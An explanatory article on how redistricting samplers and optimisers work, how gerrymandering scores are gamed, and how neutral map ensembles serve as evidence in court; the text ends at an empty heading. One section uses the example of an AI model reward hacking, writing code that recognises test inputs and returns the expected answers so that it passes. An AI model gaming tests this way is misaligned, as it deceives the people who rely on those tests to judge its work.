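# How redistricting algorithms find extreme maps, and what that shows about AI systems that game a fixed score

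## Districts, votes and the scores used to judge a map

Redistricting means redrawing the boundaries of the districts that elect a legislature's members. In the United States it normally happens every ten years, after the census, and in most states the legislature itself draws the lines. Each district elects the candidate with the most votes, so a party's share of the seats depends on where its voters live relative to the lines as well as on how many voters it has. Whoever draws the lines can exploit this, a practice called gerrymandering. The name dates to 1812, when a cartoonist saw a salamander in the outline of a Massachusetts district that Governor Elbridge Gerry had approved.

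Moving district lines can greatly change how many seats lean toward each party, even when every vote stays the same. *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (Clark, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compares two 2021 plans for Ohio, which has 15 congressional seats and where Republicans had about 54% of the statewide vote. Under the official redistricting commission's plan, 13 districts leaned Republican and 2 leaned Democratic. Under a citizens' commission's plan, 8 leaned Republican and 7 leaned Democratic.

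Mathematicians and political scientists have written programs that draw thousands of lawful maps. They have also devised scores, which are formulas that turn a map and past votes into one number meant to measure fairness. A program that draws maps can also search for one that scores well and still gives a party about as many seats as it could ever get. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem, because they train programs to raise a number that stands in for what they want.

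### A map as a graph

A district plan, or map, assigns every precinct or census block in a state to one district. A precinct is a local voting area, and a census block is a much smaller unit defined by the Census Bureau. *Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019) puts most states at five to ten thousand precincts and several hundred thousand blocks. The paper treats a state as a graph, which is a set of points, or vertices, with lines, or edges, joining some pairs of them. Each vertex is a precinct, labeled with its population, and an edge joins two precincts that border each other. A map with k districts assigns each vertex a number from 1 to k. This representation records which precincts are in the same district but leaves out rivers, highways and the exact course of boundaries.

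Most of the usual rules translate into conditions on this labelled graph, some more cleanly than others. Equal population is the clean one. If P is the population of the state, each district must hold a number of people between

(1 − ε) × P/k and (1 + ε) × P/k,

where ε is the tolerance. States often balance their congressional districts almost to the person. Researchers who build maps out of whole precincts cannot get that close and accept something like 1% or 2%. DeFord and colleagues think this does little harm, because a mapmaker can usually even out the remainder block by block without disturbing the map's other measurable features.

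Contiguity means that each district is in one piece, though cases such as islands and precincts that touch only at a corner take some judgement. Compactness is harder to judge, because most states ask for it but very few try to define it, and in practice people judge it by eye. DeFord and colleagues count cut edges, meaning edges whose two ends lie in different districts. A district with long tentacles has a long border that cuts many edges, so a low count corresponds fairly well to what people mean by a tidy map. To measure how well a map keeps counties and towns whole, one can count how many are split between districts, though there is no agreed best measure. The National Conference of State Legislatures, or NCSL (2021), counted contiguity rules in all 50 states, rules on preserving political subdivisions such as counties in 44, and compactness rules in 40.

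These rules allow an enormous number of maps. Minnesota, for example, builds each state Senate district out of two neighbouring House districts. Even if the House districts stay fixed and a mapmaker can only choose how to pair them, more than 6 × 10^18 Senate maps are possible. If the mapmaker can redraw the House districts too, DeFord and colleagues consider 10^100 a reasonable guess. Nobody can list all of a state's lawful maps and pick the best one, so people can only sample them or search among them. A mapmaker with partisan aims also has many maps to choose from without breaking a rule.

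### Packing and cracking

Partisan mapmakers use that room in two ways, called cracking and packing. The U.S. Supreme Court described both in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, a 2019 case about maps in North Carolina and Maryland. Cracking divides a party's supporters among several districts so that they fall short of a majority in each. Packing concentrates supporters in one district, where they win by a huge margin with many extra votes that could have helped their party in other districts.

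Take an invented state with five districts of 100 voters each and two parties, A and B. Exactly half of the 500 voters support A. One map gives A these percentages, district by district:

80, 43, 43, 42, 42.

Another gives it

60, 55, 51, 44, 40.

Party A has 250 votes under both maps. The first map packs 80 of them into one district, which A wins, and cracks the other 170 across four districts, which A loses by 14 or 16 points each. Under the second map, A wins three seats, one of them narrowly.

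However, a district can be packed, and a map can have a partisan tilt (in the general sense that it favours one party), without anyone having intended it. Bischoff's *Geometry Reveals the Tricks behind Gerrymandering* describes a 2013 study of Florida's vote in the 2000 presidential election, which was nearly a tie. The researchers used a nonpartisan algorithm to draw the most compact districts that the state's rules allowed, and the results still mostly favoured Republicans. Democrats were concentrated in the cities, where they won overwhelmingly, and they lost narrowly nearly everywhere else. *Quantifying gerrymandering using the vote distribution* (Warrington, 2017) cites work suggesting that such geography can give a party more than 55% of the seats on 50% of the vote.

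### The scores

The simplest score is the seat count, the number of districts each party would win given some set of past votes. Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, treat it as the foundation for all the other scores, reasoning that the purpose of a gerrymander is to win seats. Judging whether a map is fair also requires some idea of how many seats a party ought to have won. The other scores are either based on different ideas about that or designed to avoid needing one. Published versions of these scores use different sign conventions, which causes confusion. Below, a positive value always indicates an advantage for party A.

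The efficiency gap rests on the notion of a wasted vote. Every vote for a losing candidate counts as wasted, and so does every vote for a winner beyond half of the votes in the district. Then

efficiency gap = (B's wasted votes − A's wasted votes) / all votes.

In the first map of the invented state, A wastes 30 votes in its packed district and all 170 of its votes in the other four, for a total of 200. B wastes its 20 votes in the packed district and surpluses of 7, 7, 8 and 8 in the districts it wins, for a total of 50. The efficiency gap is (50 − 200)/500, or 30% against A. In the second map, A wastes 100 votes and B wastes 150, so the gap is 10% in A's favour.

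If turnout is the same in every district, a little algebra removes the wasted votes altogether. Writing V for A's share of the vote and S for its share of the seats,

efficiency gap = (S − 1/2) − 2 × (V − 1/2).

An efficiency gap of zero, the perfect score, means that each percentage point of the vote above half brings two percentage points of seats above half, so seats are not proportional to votes. In Warrington's example, a party with 53% of the vote gets 56% of the seats. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the efficiency gap is zero even though a party takes all 12 seats when its proportional share would be 9.

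The mean-median difference is easier to compute:

mean-median difference = A's median district share − A's mean district share.

A few landslide wins pull a party's mean vote share above its median, so packing A's voters tends to make the median minus the mean negative. The difference is −7 points for the first map (43 − 50) and +1 point for the second (51 − 50).

The partisan bias score measures how far A's share of the seats would be from half if the statewide vote were tied.

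partisan bias score = A's seat share at a tied vote − 1/2.

Real elections are seldom tied, so the votes have to be adjusted to simulate a tie. The standard method is uniform swing, which adds the same number of points to A's share in every district until the average reaches 50%. In *Implementing partisan symmetry*, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) work through Oregon's 2016 congressional races, where the Republican shares were 22.1, 38.3, 41.7, 44.6 and 71.9. The average is 43.7, and Republicans won one seat of five. Adding 6.3 points everywhere lifts only the 44.6 district from below 50% to just above it, so at a tied vote Republicans would hold two seats of five. That is 40% of the seats, so the partisan bias score is −10 points from the Republican side. The mean-median difference for the same races is about −2 points. Under uniform swing, both scores can be read from the seats-votes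 curve, a staircase that plots A's seat share against its vote share as the swing varies. The partisan bias score measures how far the staircase passes above or below the point where half the votes bring half the seats, and the mean-median difference measures how far it passes to one side of that point. A related measure, the partisan Gini score, is the area between the staircase and the same staircase drawn from the other party's side.

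The method's main weakness is that it assumes a uniform swing, but voters do not shift by the same amount everywhere. DeFord, Dhamankar and their co-authors object that a method of this kind makes a fairness test depend heavily on vote prediction, the least reliable part of election modelling.

Warrington's declination does without a swing. Line up the districts from A's worst to A's best and plot A's share in each. Mark the average point of the districts A loses, the average point of the districts A wins, and the point on the 50% line where losing turns into winning. If the three lie on a straight line, the declination is zero. Warrington's reasoning is that 50% has no special place in the way voters happen to be spread over a state, so a sharp bend exactly there suggests that somebody treated it as special. Let A win a fraction w of the districts with an average share of a, and lose a fraction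 l with an average share of b. With the sign turned so that positive favours A,

declination = [arctan((1 − 2b)/l) − arctan((2a − 1)/w)] / 90°.

The two angles for the first map are 10.6° and 71.6°, which gives a declination of −0.68. For the second map they are 21.8° and 10.1°, which gives +0.13. When one party wins every seat, there is only one average point, so the declination is undefined.

| | 80, 43, 43, 42, 42 | 60, 55, 51, 44, 40 |
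|---|---|---|
| Seats for A | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Efficiency gap | −30% | +10% |
| Mean-median difference | −7 points | +1 point |
| Partisan bias score | −30 points | +10 points |
| Declination | −0.68 | +0.13 |

The efficiency gap and the partisan bias score agree here only because the vote is tied. When V = 1/2, the second term of the efficiency gap is zero, so both scores equal S − 1/2. In Oregon, if turnout had been equal, the efficiency gap would have been about −17%, compared with a partisan bias score of −10 points.

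Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee, who proposed the efficiency gap as a legal test, used 8% as the line between presumptively valid and invalid maps, according to Ratliff and colleagues. Every possible map of the invented state would fail that test, because five seats cannot be split evenly between tied parties, and so the efficiency gap can never be closer to zero than 10%.

Even so, the mean-median difference and the partisan bias score are still built into tools such as the websites Dave's Redistricting App and PlanScore and the program Maptitude, according to *Bounds and Bugs* (2024). Different scores may give contradictory results for the same map. Ramsay (2025), in *'Partisan Bias' is Like 'Cancer'*, compared eight measures on 4.6 million computer-drawn maps of seven states. In Illinois, the efficiency gap and a plain measure of disproportionality showed an advantage for different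 parties in 72% of the maps. Under one congressional map of New York, Democrats would probably win five more of the 26 seats than their proportional share, yet the mean-median difference and the declination both indicated a Republican advantage. About 65% of New York's voters are Democrats, and any map will pack them into some districts.

The fault lies partly in the vocabulary rather than the scores. As the title of Ramsay's paper suggests, "partisan bias" covers several different conditions, and Ramsay gives the partisan bias score another name to distinguish it from the rest. That score is one of several formulas meant to measure the general idea of partisan tilt.

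### What American law forbids

No such number has become the legal test in federal courts. The Supreme Court held in *Rucho*, by five votes to four, that claims of partisan gerrymandering are political questions beyond the reach of federal courts. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution provides no standard of fairness between parties, and so no answer to "How much is too much?" The majority also rejected measuring a map against a baseline built from the state's own districting criteria, calling this approach indeterminate and arbitrary.

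The Court left open remedies under state law. Districts may generally favour a party unless a state's constitution or statutes forbid it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). NCSL counted 17 states with such a rule in 2021. Utah's voters had gone further in 2018 by approving an initiative that named partisan symmetry as a measure for judging maps.

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 constrained mapmakers by allowing challenges to maps that diluted the votes of racial minorities by packing or cracking them. In April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed Section 2 sharply in *Louisiana v. Callais*. *Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition* (Kenny, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the holding as allowing mapmakers to consider minority voting power only after all other considerations, including explicit partisan gerrymandering. A legislature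 can therefore put party advantage first even where this denies minority voters the chance to elect their preferred candidate. Justice Kagan's dissent described the "now-completed demolition" of the Act, as the National Constitution Center reports in *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*. Mark Gaber of the Campaign Legal Center, which litigates such cases, told Wang (2026), in *AI Is Already In the Redistricting Fight*, that the Court had substantially narrowed Section 2 without eliminating it.

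New maps quickly followed the ruling. Tennessee's legislators broke up a majority-minority district in Memphis and said openly that their aims were partisan. Florida had started earlier because it expected the ruling. Its governor sent the legislature a map intended to yield four more Republican seats, and the legislature adopted it two days later without learning who had drawn it. Texas and California had already redrawn their maps for party gain. Missouri's highest court blocked a new map and called for a statewide vote on it.

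### Proxies, gaming and reward hacking

When a law or commission adopts a score, mapmakers have a reason to aim for a good value. Every score in the table is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure. To game a score is to reach a good value while failing the goal it stands for. Suppose party A had 55% of the vote in the invented state, and its mapmaker drew five districts where A's shares were 59%, 57%, 55%, 53% and 51%. A wins all five seats, yet the mean-median difference is zero because the median equals the mean. The efficiency gap, at 40%, would reveal the imbalance. Real geography constrains mapmakers more than this example does, but Ratliff and colleagues gamed all four scores they tried, each on at least some real maps.

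Reward hacking is the counterpart in AI: a system earns high reward, the number that training pushes it to increase, in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a company that wants working software might train a model to write code and reward it whenever the code passes a set of tests. Code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers will also pass, and if the model produces such code during training, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. The tests are a proxy for working software, much as the efficiency gap is a proxy for fairness. Both are fixed graders, meaning scoring rules that stay the same throughout the search. A gerrymanderer knows what the score is for and sets out to defeat it, but reward hacking can happen without any such intention.

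### Three kinds of program that go by the name of AI

Press reports tend to call all redistricting software "A.I.", though the label covers programs that have little in common. The algorithms that analyse maps generate large numbers of random maps but do not learn from them. Wang, writing in *Time*, compares these algorithms to ChatGPT and Claude and wrongly describes them as "trained on millions of randomly generated maps".

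A sampler draws many lawful maps at random. The one in *Recombination* starts from a single map, merges two neighbouring districts, randomly splits the merged area into two parts of equal population, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. It uses a graph, a list of rules and random numbers, and requires no training.

An optimiser looks for the map that does best on some measure, such as compactness or the number of Republican seats. *On the computational tractability of a geographic clustering problem arising in redistricting* (2020) defines both an optimisation problem and a sampling problem. The optimisation problem is to divide a graph into k connected parts of roughly equal weight so as to minimise a chosen score. The sampling problem is to pick at random, with equal probability, one of the divisions that have a given score. Optimisers need not learn anything, and researchers were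 already using computers to improve maps step by step in the 1960s. They introduced randomness by shuffling the punched cards and running them through again.

A language model is a neural network that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of text. It might write the code for a sampler, comment on a draft or propose a plan. Reports of "AI" in map-drawing do not always make clear whether a language model was involved. Paul Mitchell, the demographer who drew California's new map, told Wang that AI had helped guide the process. But one of the uses he described was comparing the human draft, which split 60 cities, with a program's own maps, 90% of which split only 34. A sampler can produce that comparison without a language model.

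Sampling and optimising can give very different answers. Kenny and colleagues used both to estimate how *Callais* would affect the House of Representatives. They counted minority-opportunity districts, roughly those where minority voters can usually elect the candidate they prefer. In maps sampled without regard to race or party, the national total was only about 1.9 lower than in maps sampled under the old reading of the Voting Rights Act. When they instead optimised each state's map to give the party controlling its legislature as many safe seats as possible, about 13 more of these districts disappeared.

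## Drawing thousands of neutral maps as a baseline

In the 1960s some writers expected computers to end gerrymandering. The economist William Vickrey argued in 1961 that, with no agreed standard for a fair map, states should settle for a fair procedure, one so mechanical that nobody could predict its results in detail. He thought this would be "not at all difficult", as Magleby and Mosesson (2018) recount in *A New Approach for Developing Neutral Redistricting Plans*. In 1964 Edward Forrest wrote that because a computer does not know how to gerrymander, "the electronically generated map can't be anything but unbiased".

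The hope failed mainly because people write the instructions. As Becker and Solomon point out in *Redistricting algorithms*, a computer has no built-in way to tell a good map from a bad one. Somebody has to define "better" and decide, for instance, how many split counties to accept for a small gain in population balance. Slightly different weights can lead to a very different map. Even if everyone agreed on a formula, no practical program can find the best map of a whole state except under the simplest measures.

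Researchers now mostly use computers to compare maps instead. They draw an ensemble, a large collection of maps that all meet stated rules. If the program has no party data, the ensemble can serve as a neutral baseline that shows what the rules and geography alone tend to produce.

### Why zero is the wrong yardstick

Most of the scores are zero for a map that treats the parties equally, but neutral maps often have other scores. In several Massachusetts elections, Republicans won about 30% of the vote but were spread so evenly across the state that no set of single-member districts could have given them a seat. McWhorter and DeFord (2025) mention this case in *Free Elections in the Free State*, then draw millions of maps for New Hampshire bodies, including the five-district Executive Council. The council's neutral maps typically had a partisan bias score of about 10 points in the Democrats'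 favour, which means Democrats would win three of the five seats at a tied vote. The map in force favoured Republicans. Because five seats cannot split evenly, a 10-point advantage for either party is equally far from zero, but the baseline shows that only the Democratic advantage is typical of neutral maps.

A baseline also helps to test a common defence. When Democratic voters challenged Wisconsin's legislative map in the 2010s, Republicans answered that their advantage came from the concentration of Democrats in cities. If geography alone gives a party an advantage, the neutral maps will show it too, and only the advantage beyond that needs another explanation. Imai (2026) argues in *Using Algorithms to Detect Gerrymandering and Improve Legislative Redistricting* that comparisons with other states or earlier decades separate the effect of geography from the rest less well, because geography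 and rules differ. For a court case in Ohio, Imai drew 5,000 maps that followed the state's rules, including a requirement to keep at least 65 of its 88 counties whole.

### Why not give every map an equal chance?

A state has far too many lawful maps to list, so researchers have to sample them. If every map has the same chance of being picked, nearly all the maps in the sample will be absurd, because there are far more ways to draw a winding boundary than a straight one. When four districts divide a six-by-six grid, the number of cut edges (pairs of neighboring squares in different districts) ranges from 12 to 28, but over 93% of the maps have at least 21. At the scale of a real state, according to Becker and Solomon, more than 99.999% of balanced, contiguous maps have shapes too wild for anyone to consider. Equal-chance sampling is also very hard to do. DeFord and colleagues cite a proof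 that a fast general method for it would overturn a widely held belief about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

Older programs moved one precinct at a time from one district to its neighbour. This tended to produce long, tangled borders, and it took a very long time to reach a map much different from the starting one. DeFord and colleagues could still make out the starting map after a million such moves.

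### Recombination

Recombination redraws two whole districts at a time. Each step relies on a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects every precinct in an area without forming a loop. Removing any one edge from a tree leaves exactly two connected pieces, so the new districts are sure to be contiguous. One step goes like this:

1. Pick at random an edge that crosses a district border, and merge the two districts that it joins.
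2. Draw a random spanning tree of the merged area.
3. Find the edges of the tree whose removal would leave two pieces of equal population, within the tolerance. If there are none, draw another tree. If there are several, pick one at random.
4. Remove that edge and make the two pieces the new districts. The rest of the map stays as it was.

This procedure strongly favours compact districts, because a plump district has many more spanning trees than a thin one. The number of trees that can produce a given split is

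trees in one district × trees in the other × edges between the two.

A straight cut across the middle of a four-by-four grid of 16 equal-population precincts leaves two blocks of two by four. Each block has 56 spanning trees and four edges join the blocks, so 56 × 56 × 4 = 12,544 spanning trees of the whole grid can produce this split. The same grid can also be divided into two interlocking combs, each with a spine of four precincts along one side and two teeth of two precincts. Each comb has one spanning tree and ten edges join the combs, so only 10 trees can produce this split. If every tree is equally likely, the straight cut is over 1,200 times as likely as the combs. On a 50-by-50 grid, DeFord and colleagues compared a tidy division with a snaky one and found a ratio of more than 10^900.

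So the kind of map that recombination tends to produce is clear, and it roughly matches what most states ask for. But nobody has worked out exactly how likely a long run is to produce each map. DeFord and colleagues think a simple formula for those probabilities is neither necessary nor sufficient for practical work. They would rather have an explanation of which kinds of map a method tends to produce and how those fit the law, along with evidence that the results hold up across repeated runs. In their experiments, tens of thousands of steps gave stable results for the roughly 9,000 precincts of Pennsylvania and about 100,000 census blocks in Virginia.

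A slower variant, reversible recombination, does have a known distribution. It rejects many of the proposed steps, at rates that make the program move from any map P to any map Q as often, in the long run, as from Q to P. The result is the spanning tree distribution, in which a map's probability is proportional to

t₁ × t₂ × … × t_k,

where t₁ is the number of spanning trees in district 1, and so on. The price is that the program typically stays on the same map for thousands of steps. Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025), in *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, ran it for a billion steps per ensemble, compared with 50 million for the ordinary version, and in some states and chambers even that was not enough. On most scores the reversible version gave results close to those of some ordinary variants, but none of these matched it consistently enough to replace it.

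### Sequential Monte Carlo

Recombination keeps altering one map. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans* (McCartan and Imai, 2020) presents a method that builds many maps from scratch in parallel. Sequential Monte Carlo starts with, say, 10,000 blank copies of the state. In each copy, the program draws a spanning tree and cuts it to split off one district of the right population. It then weights each partly drawn map to correct for the difference between how often the cutting procedure produces such a map and how often the user wants it to appear. To start the next round, the program selects from these partial maps at random in proportion to their weights, so it may copy some several times and drop others. The rounds continue until every map has all its districts.

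The user chooses the distribution in advance. In the current version of the method, which O'Sullivan, Imai and McCartan (2026) describe in *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation*, a map's probability is proportional to

e^(−J) × (t₁ × t₂ × … × t_k)^ρ.

J is a penalty for whatever the user wants to discourage, such as split towns, and ρ controls the preference for compact districts. With no penalty and ρ = 1, the result is the spanning tree distribution again. On the four-by-four grid, the straight cut is then 3,136 times as probable as the combs. With ρ = 1/2 it is 56 times as probable, and with ρ = 0 the two are equally probable. In practice users have little freedom to change ρ, because the sampling works much worse when it is below about 0.7 or above 1.3. O'Sullivan and colleagues warn that the usual setting, ρ = 1, makes the computation easier but has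 "no normative significance".

They also prove that the sample approaches the chosen distribution as the number of copies grows. With a realistic number, repeated copying may leave most of the surviving maps descended from a few early ones and sharing many of their districts. With fewer than 20,000 copies, the original method often struggled beyond about 25 districts. O'Sullivan and colleagues reduce the problem by adding merge-and-split steps, much like those of recombination, between rounds, which let them sample maps for the 203-district Pennsylvania House of Representatives.

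Both families of methods depend heavily on counting trees, which is a drawback if a state's law requires something else. *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* (2025) and *The Marked Edge Walk* (2025) propose samplers for a wider range of rules. According to *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (2026), there is evidence that both can move away from the spanning tree distribution, but researchers still don't know which distributions can be sampled well.

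### Checking the sample

For a small test problem, researchers can compare a sample of maps with the complete list. Imai did this with a six-by-six grid, which can be divided into six equal connected districts in 451,206 ways. No such list exists for a real state, so researchers have to rely on indirect checks, which can reveal that a sample is bad but can't prove that it is good.

The most common check on a sampler is to repeat the run from different starting maps, because the results should not depend on the starting map if the sampler has explored the possibilities properly. Tapp and colleagues compared runs by their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A distance of 0.01 means that, for any value of a score, the share of maps below that value differs by at most one percentage point between the two runs. They made five ensembles from different starting maps for each of 21 legislative bodies, and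 no two ensembles for the same body were more than 0.026 apart on any score. Many researchers instead use R-hat, which compares the runs' averages, and accept values below 1.05. Tapp and colleagues point out that this test is much weaker, since by their formula two runs can pass it even if their averages are about 0.3 standard deviations apart.

Another check asks how much information the sample contains. Successive maps in a run resemble each other, so 20,000 of them may be worth far fewer independent ones. Tapp and colleagues estimate the effective sample size as

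n × (1 − γ) / (1 + γ),

where n is the number of maps and γ is the correlation between the score of one map and that of the next. If γ is 0.5, then 20,000 maps are worth about 6,667. How many one needs depends on the question. An effective sample of 21 is enough to estimate an average as loosely as the R-hat rule allows, while matching the whole distribution to within about 0.01 takes about 15,000. To keep γ low, Tapp and colleagues saved only every 2,500th map of the ordinary runs.

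It is also useful to count how often the same district appears across the maps. In the reversible ensemble for North Carolina's lower house, a randomly chosen district appeared about 14 times on average, although the researchers had saved only every 50,000th map. But repetition can be harmless. In another ensemble for the same chamber, drawn with a strong preference for keeping counties whole, one district appeared in 18,651 of the 20,000 maps. It consisted of one or more whole counties with the right total population, and a human mapmaker would probably have kept it too.

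### Choices that move the result

Someone has to turn the state's rules into settings, so even a well-drawn sample can be the wrong baseline. Tapp and colleagues varied the settings across 315 ensembles in seven states. Their usual population tolerance was 1% for congressional districts and 5% for state legislative ones, and using half or one and a half times that tolerance did not noticeably change any of the scores.

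How the program treats counties matters more. It gives each edge a random weight and picks the tree with the lowest total weight, and researchers can add extra weight to edges that cross a county line. The tree then crosses county lines less often, so a cut is less likely to break up a county. Going from no extra weight to the largest amount changed the average number of Democratic seats most in North Carolina's 120-seat lower house, by 0.74. It changed the number of competitive seats in Wisconsin's lower house by almost three. Settings that affect compactness usually had milder effects, though in New York's lower house they shifted about half a seat to the Democrats. Neither the county weights nor the compactness settings helped the same party everywhere.

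These are small shifts for chambers of that size. A map that gives a party six more seats than the baseline will remain unusual under any of these settings, but a map that gives it one more may not. So the Supreme Court's objection in *Rucho* that such baselines are indeterminate is fair when a map is close to the baseline, but weak when it is far from it.

The choice of past elections affects every partisan score, although it doesn't affect which maps a neutral program draws. In New Hampshire in 2020, the Republican candidate for governor won by more than 30 points while Joe Biden won the presidential vote by 7. McWhorter and DeFord scored their maps with eight different elections. By the efficiency gap, the actual Executive Council map was better for Republicans than the neutral maps in close elections but better for Democrats in landslides, so an analyst who used a single election could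 have reached either conclusion. The mean-median difference indicated a Republican advantage in all eight elections.

A baseline can also be challenged over the rules its program leaves out. In a 2024 case about race and South Carolina's congressional map, the Supreme Court faulted Imai's baseline because the program had not kept District 1 fairly safe for Republicans, which the legislature said it wanted. The objection has some force in a case about race, since racial and partisan motives can produce the same lines. It would make no sense in a case about partisan gerrymandering, because there the baseline should leave out the partisan motive. One side in a lawsuit can also offer a plainly faulty baseline, as happened in Utah.

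### Do the criteria conflict?

The majority in *Rucho* also asked how mapmakers should rank competing criteria. *Redistricting Without Tradeoffs* (Stephanopoulos, 2026) used very large ensembles to find out how much these criteria compete. The study covers congressional and state legislative maps in Florida, Illinois, Michigan, New York, North Carolina, Ohio and Wisconsin. For each of the 21 bodies, Stephanopoulos's collaborators ran recombination 14 times, with various settings and starting maps, for 50 million steps each. The runs produced 14.7 billion maps in total, and the collaborators kept 20,000 from each run.

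Stephanopoulos scored the maps on compactness, respect for counties, competitiveness, minority representation and partisan fairness, which was measured by the size of the efficiency gap regardless of which party it favoured. Stephanopoulos then calculated correlations for seven pairs of criteria. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when two measures are unrelated. Of 143 correlations, 105 were smaller than 0.1 in either direction and only nine were larger than 0.3. Only four of those nine were conflicts, in which maps that did better on one criterion tended to do worse on the other. The strongest conflict, at −0.58, was between competitiveness and partisan fairness in New York's congressional maps.

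The pattern was similar, though less pronounced, in congressional maps for 44 states that another team had drawn with sequential Monte Carlo. About half of the 203 correlations were below 0.1, and 33 were above 0.3. States with eight or fewer districts had stronger correlations, perhaps because they have fewer possible maps and because a measure based on seats can take only a few values there.

Stephanopoulos suggests that so many judges and scholars see conflicts between redistricting criteria everywhere because they imagine adjusting one particular map. To test this, Stephanopoulos started from a map that court-appointed experts had drawn for North Carolina and ran 100 short chains of 100 steps each. On average, the maps became less compact and followed county lines less closely, which made the experts' map look like the best possible. But 948 of the 20,000 maps in the main ensemble did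 better on both measures, though they were very different from the experts' map.

The study's settings only approximate each state's law and leave out requirements such as keeping cities or communities together, so Stephanopoulos calls the ensembles suggestive rather than authoritative. The ensembles also provide little evidence about extreme maps, because two criteria that are unrelated among ordinary maps may still conflict when one is maximized. Stephanopoulos found mostly gentle trade-offs among the best maps in each ensemble, but a search designed to find extreme maps, such as short bursts, might well find more extreme ones. The legal use of the findings has also narrowed. According to a note in the online version of *Redistricting Without Tradeoffs*, *Callais* now requires people who sue over minority representation to offer maps that also achieve the state's political goals, which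 will probably be impossible in many cases.

Weak trade-offs between compactness and partisan fairness help a commission that wants a map with both, but they are equally useful to a gerrymanderer. If the two criteria are nearly unrelated, a rule requiring compact districts does little to prevent a lopsided map. Stephanopoulos acknowledges that the same technology could help someone disguise such a map.

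### Is a typical map a fair one?

Many people object that a neutral baseline shows only which maps are typical, and that typical maps may be unfair. In *Nonpartisan redistricting won’t fix gerrymandering*, written for Protect Democracy, Penrose and Raderstorf (2026) argue that districts drawn without regard to party or race tend to over-represent rural voters, who are generally Republican, and white voters, at the expense of urban and minority voters. On this view, a court that accepts a map because it resembles the baseline also accepts a disadvantage built into the method.

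Tapp and colleagues explain why compactness has no consistent effect on a party's seats with the example of a state where Democrats have 45% of the vote and live mostly in cities. If every district were so contorted that it contained the same mix of voters as the whole state, Democrats would have 45% everywhere and win no seats. As districts become more compact, some fall mostly within cities, and Democrats begin to win seats. If districts become more compact still, Democrats may be packed into a few city districts, as they were in the compact Florida maps. A preference for compact districts can therefore help or hurt a party, even when nobody who chose it had a party in mind.

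Neutral maps tend to favour rural voters, but not always. Those for New Hampshire's Executive Council leaned slightly Democratic, and in Massachusetts Republicans lose out. The evidence on minority voters is more consistent. Magleby and Mosesson drew 10,000 maps each for Mississippi, Virginia and Texas, using only population and contiguity, and found that the maps in force in 2012 had more majority-minority districts than expected from neutral drawing. A court that treated the neutral maps as the ideal would have counted those extra districts as a defect.

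Defenders of baselines can reply that a baseline helps separate what a mapmaker did from what the rules and the geography would have produced anyway, which a court needs to know if the charge is deliberate manipulation. It does not show how many seats a party deserves. This defense holds as long as people use the baseline only as evidence about the mapmaker and don't treat the middle of the ensemble as a target, because the middle depends partly on settings like ρ that researchers chose for convenience.

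Someone who wants better representation for city voters can still choose an unusually fair map from the ensemble instead of a typical one. Stephanopoulos prints four neutral maps of North Carolina that rank in the top quarter for compactness, respect for counties and competitiveness, and in the top tenth for partisan fairness and minority representation. Their efficiency gaps are at most 1.3%. But where a party's voters are spread as evenly as Republicans in Massachusetts, there may be no such map, and only a different way of electing members would give that party seats.

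## Testing one map for signs of deliberate optimisation

If a mapmaker works hard to tilt a map, it should be more tilted than nearly all neutral maps. Most random changes to the map should also reduce its tilt, because it was carefully tuned. There is a statistical test for each of these signs, and expert witnesses used both tests in the lawsuit over Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map.

### Ranking a map within a neutral baseline

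The percentile test ranks a map among the maps of a neutral baseline according to some score. Wesley Pegden, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, explained the logic from the witness stand in *League of Women Voters of Pennsylvania v. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, 2017). Draw 1,000 maps at random, and suppose the actual map is more tilted than all of them. If the actual map were itself a random draw, each of the 1,001 maps would be equally likely to be the most tilted, so this would happen at most once in 1,001 times. More generally, if b of the N neutral maps are at least as tilted as the actual one,

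p-value = (b + 1) / (N + 1).

The p-value is the chance that a map chosen at random from the baseline would give a result at least this extreme, not the chance that somebody drew the map fairly.

Jowei Chen, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew 500 neutral maps for the people who challenged Pennsylvania's map. In February 2018 the challengers used them to judge a replacement that legislative leaders had proposed, according to the League of Women Voters of Pennsylvania's *Petitioners' Brief in Support of Proposed Remedial Plans* (2018). Based on votes from 2008 to 2010, Republicans could expect to win 12 of the 18 districts under the replacement, but under none of the 500 neutral maps. The p-value is 1/501, or about 0.2%, the lowest that 500 maps can give. Based on votes from 2012 to 2016, they could expect to win 11 districts under the replacement and under three of the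 neutral maps, so the p-value is 4/501, or 0.8%.

A percentile does not measure the size of the tilt, because a map can be more extreme than 99% of the neutral maps and still differ only trivially from their average if the neutral maps are nearly alike. Here the difference was large, since the most common result among the neutral maps was nine seats for each party. A percentile is also meaningless unless the analyst scores every map the same way. The legislators said that their replacement was about as compact as Chen's maps, but Chen found that they had calculated compactness differently. When all the maps were scored the same way, the replacement was less compact than all 500 neutral maps on five measures and less compact than 498 of them on a sixth.

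Researchers can rank a map on many scores and with many past elections, and each extra ranking is another chance for a fluke. Suppose 20 unrelated measures each have a 1% chance of flagging a randomly drawn map. The chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 1%, each of the 20 measures would need a p-value of 0.05% or less, which requires at least 1,999 neutral maps. Scores for the same map tend to move together, so the correction is often stricter than necessary. But it doesn't help if an analyst tries many measures and reports only the best few, because readers then don't know how many tests to correct for.

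### Starting from the map itself

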